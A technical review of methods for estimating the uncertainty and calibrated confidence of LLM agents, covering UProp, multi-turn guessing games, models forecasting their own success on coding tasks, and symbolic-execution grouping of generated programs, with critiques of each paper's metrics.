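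A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. Two runs may each have a 40% chance of failing, one because the agent opened the wrong file and the other because it is about to email the wrong person. Intervening is worth much more in the second case. Deciding when to intervene therefore requires an estimate of the expected benefit compared with letting the agent continue, which a failure probability alone doesn't provide.

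### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure how much uncertainty a decision inherits from earlier ones. For the decision $y_t$ at step $t$,

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, and the second is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. Suppose an agent picks one of two files with equal probability, and the file fully determines the edit it makes. A score for the edit alone is zero, because the file has already been chosen. The inherited uncertainty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because the agent was equally likely to choose either file.

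Computing this exactly would mean exploring every possible path. UProp instead samples ten runs, with ten possible decisions at each step, and estimates the inherited part from how different the earlier alternatives were. It doesn't check whether those alternatives would have led to different later decisions, and it compares them by matching text, so two commands with the same effect can count as different. The total also counts some uncertainty twice. In the file example, the whole run has an entropy of 0.69, but adding both parts over both steps gives 1.39. So the paper's claim that the total converges to the run's entropy can't be right, but the score can still rank runs.

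On operating-system tasks, UProp's average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven older methods, predictive entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, where models searched Wikipedia to answer questions, UProp scored 0.628 and predictive entropy 0.593. All the methods used the same samples, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. Removing the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered UProp's AUROC on the operating-system tasks by about 0.05. But predictive entropy also ignores inherited uncertainty and did better than that reduced version, so a fairer estimate of the benefit there is 0.02, which is small for a method that samples about 500 decisions on a five-step task.

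### Confidence over many turns

In a conversation, new information comes from the user. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used guessing games in which a model receives clues about a secret object or city and guesses after each one. The model's confidence should match its accuracy at every stage and rise as it receives more clues.

In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B got 19% of its guesses right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 66 percentage points when the model stated its confidence as a number, 80 for P(True) and 57 for agreement among samples. The gap was 5 points for P(Sufficient), a new score based on asking the model whether the clues so far leave just one possible answer. On quiz questions that had a single answer from the start, agreement among samples was usually the best calibrated.

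P(Sufficient) measures something slightly different from correctness, because a lucky guess can be right before the clues are enough to determine the answer. The test also compares only averages at each stage, so a method could get a perfect result while giving every guess at a stage the same score. The researchers also kept only games that ended in a right guess, so the test leaves out conversations that never reach one, where confidence shouldn't rise.

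They then replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) on the city game still rose from 52% to 67%. Llama 3.1 70B's P(Sufficient) distinguished real clues from empty exchanges better, falling from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rising to 28% after a real clue. Qwen2.5-72B's P(Sufficient), however, fell from 65% to 52% even after real clues. Users can also push a model toward a wrong answer, and *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that persuasion can worsen calibration over successive turns.

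### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at ranking them, except in the Claude family.

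In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would break even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost nothing. Declining more contracts raises profit only if the model tends to decline tasks it would fail, so Sonnet must have had some information about which tasks those were.

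The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models ignored a rising penalty for wrong answers, but the penalty here never changed, so the two findings can both be true.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to forecast their success after every tool call on 500 software engineering tasks. Only four models ranked their successes and failures significantly better at the end than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although reasoning had clearly improved stated confidence on short questions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which extends the earlier P(IK) idea to tasks with many tool calls, also found systematic overconfidence.

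Task difficulty may explain some of the difference from short questions. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), small models are overconfident on most kinds of task, and larger ones mainly on hard tasks. Models also seem bad at identifying their own limits. When *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would probably fail, along with its answer, nearly all wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. The request was nearly impossible, since a model that can supply the answer can usually answer the question, but no model pointed this out.

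### Code and the use of tests

Programs are easier to check than most agent work because a computer can run them. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) covers cases where no tests are available. The method samples several programs and groups those that behave the same way. It compares their behavior through symbolic execution, which replaces specific inputs with variables and works out what each program does along each path. The check stops at a fixed depth, so it can miss differences beyond it.

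In one example, GPT-3.5 and an older model, CodeGen, each wrote three programs to count passengers over 60. GPT-3.5's programs were all correct and behaved identically despite differences in wording, while CodeGen's were all wrong and behaved differently from each other. The most probable of the six programs was one of CodeGen's, so token probabilities would have been misleading here.

The paper's formula adds up $-\ln p$ over the groups, so a rare group counts as much as a common one, as in the original semantic entropy. For CodeGen's three programs, whose normalized probabilities were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, the formula gives about 17, while ordinary entropy would be about 0.005, which would suggest near certainty. Treating all samples as equally likely avoids this problem, and Sharma and David found that it worked about as well as using the model's probabilities.

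They then had the system abstain when uncertainty was high, and report a false-positive rate of 0.02% for programs below their correctness threshold. A system that always abstained would have a false-positive rate of zero, so this low rate means little without the share of good programs that the system rejected. The strength of the link between uncertainty and correctness is also unclear, since they describe it as strong in the abstract and weak in the introduction.

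Like other agreement scores, this one misses a mistake that all the programs share, such as a misreading of the request. Tests written from the user's requirements can catch such a mistake if they cover the case that goes wrong. If the agent writes its own tests, they can contain the same misreading as the program.
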